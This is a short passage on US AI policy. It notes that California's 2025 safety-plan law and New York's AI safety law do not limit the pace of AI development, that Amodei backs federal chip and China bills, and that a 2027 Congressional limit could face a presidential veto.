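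Neither California's 2025 law on safety plans nor New York's AI safety law limits how fast companies can develop AI. Amodei also supports three federal bills on chips and China, which could protect the American lead without slowing American companies. By early December, Congress had not passed any limit on the pace of frontier AI. If the new Congress passes one in 2027, Trump could veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override the veto.
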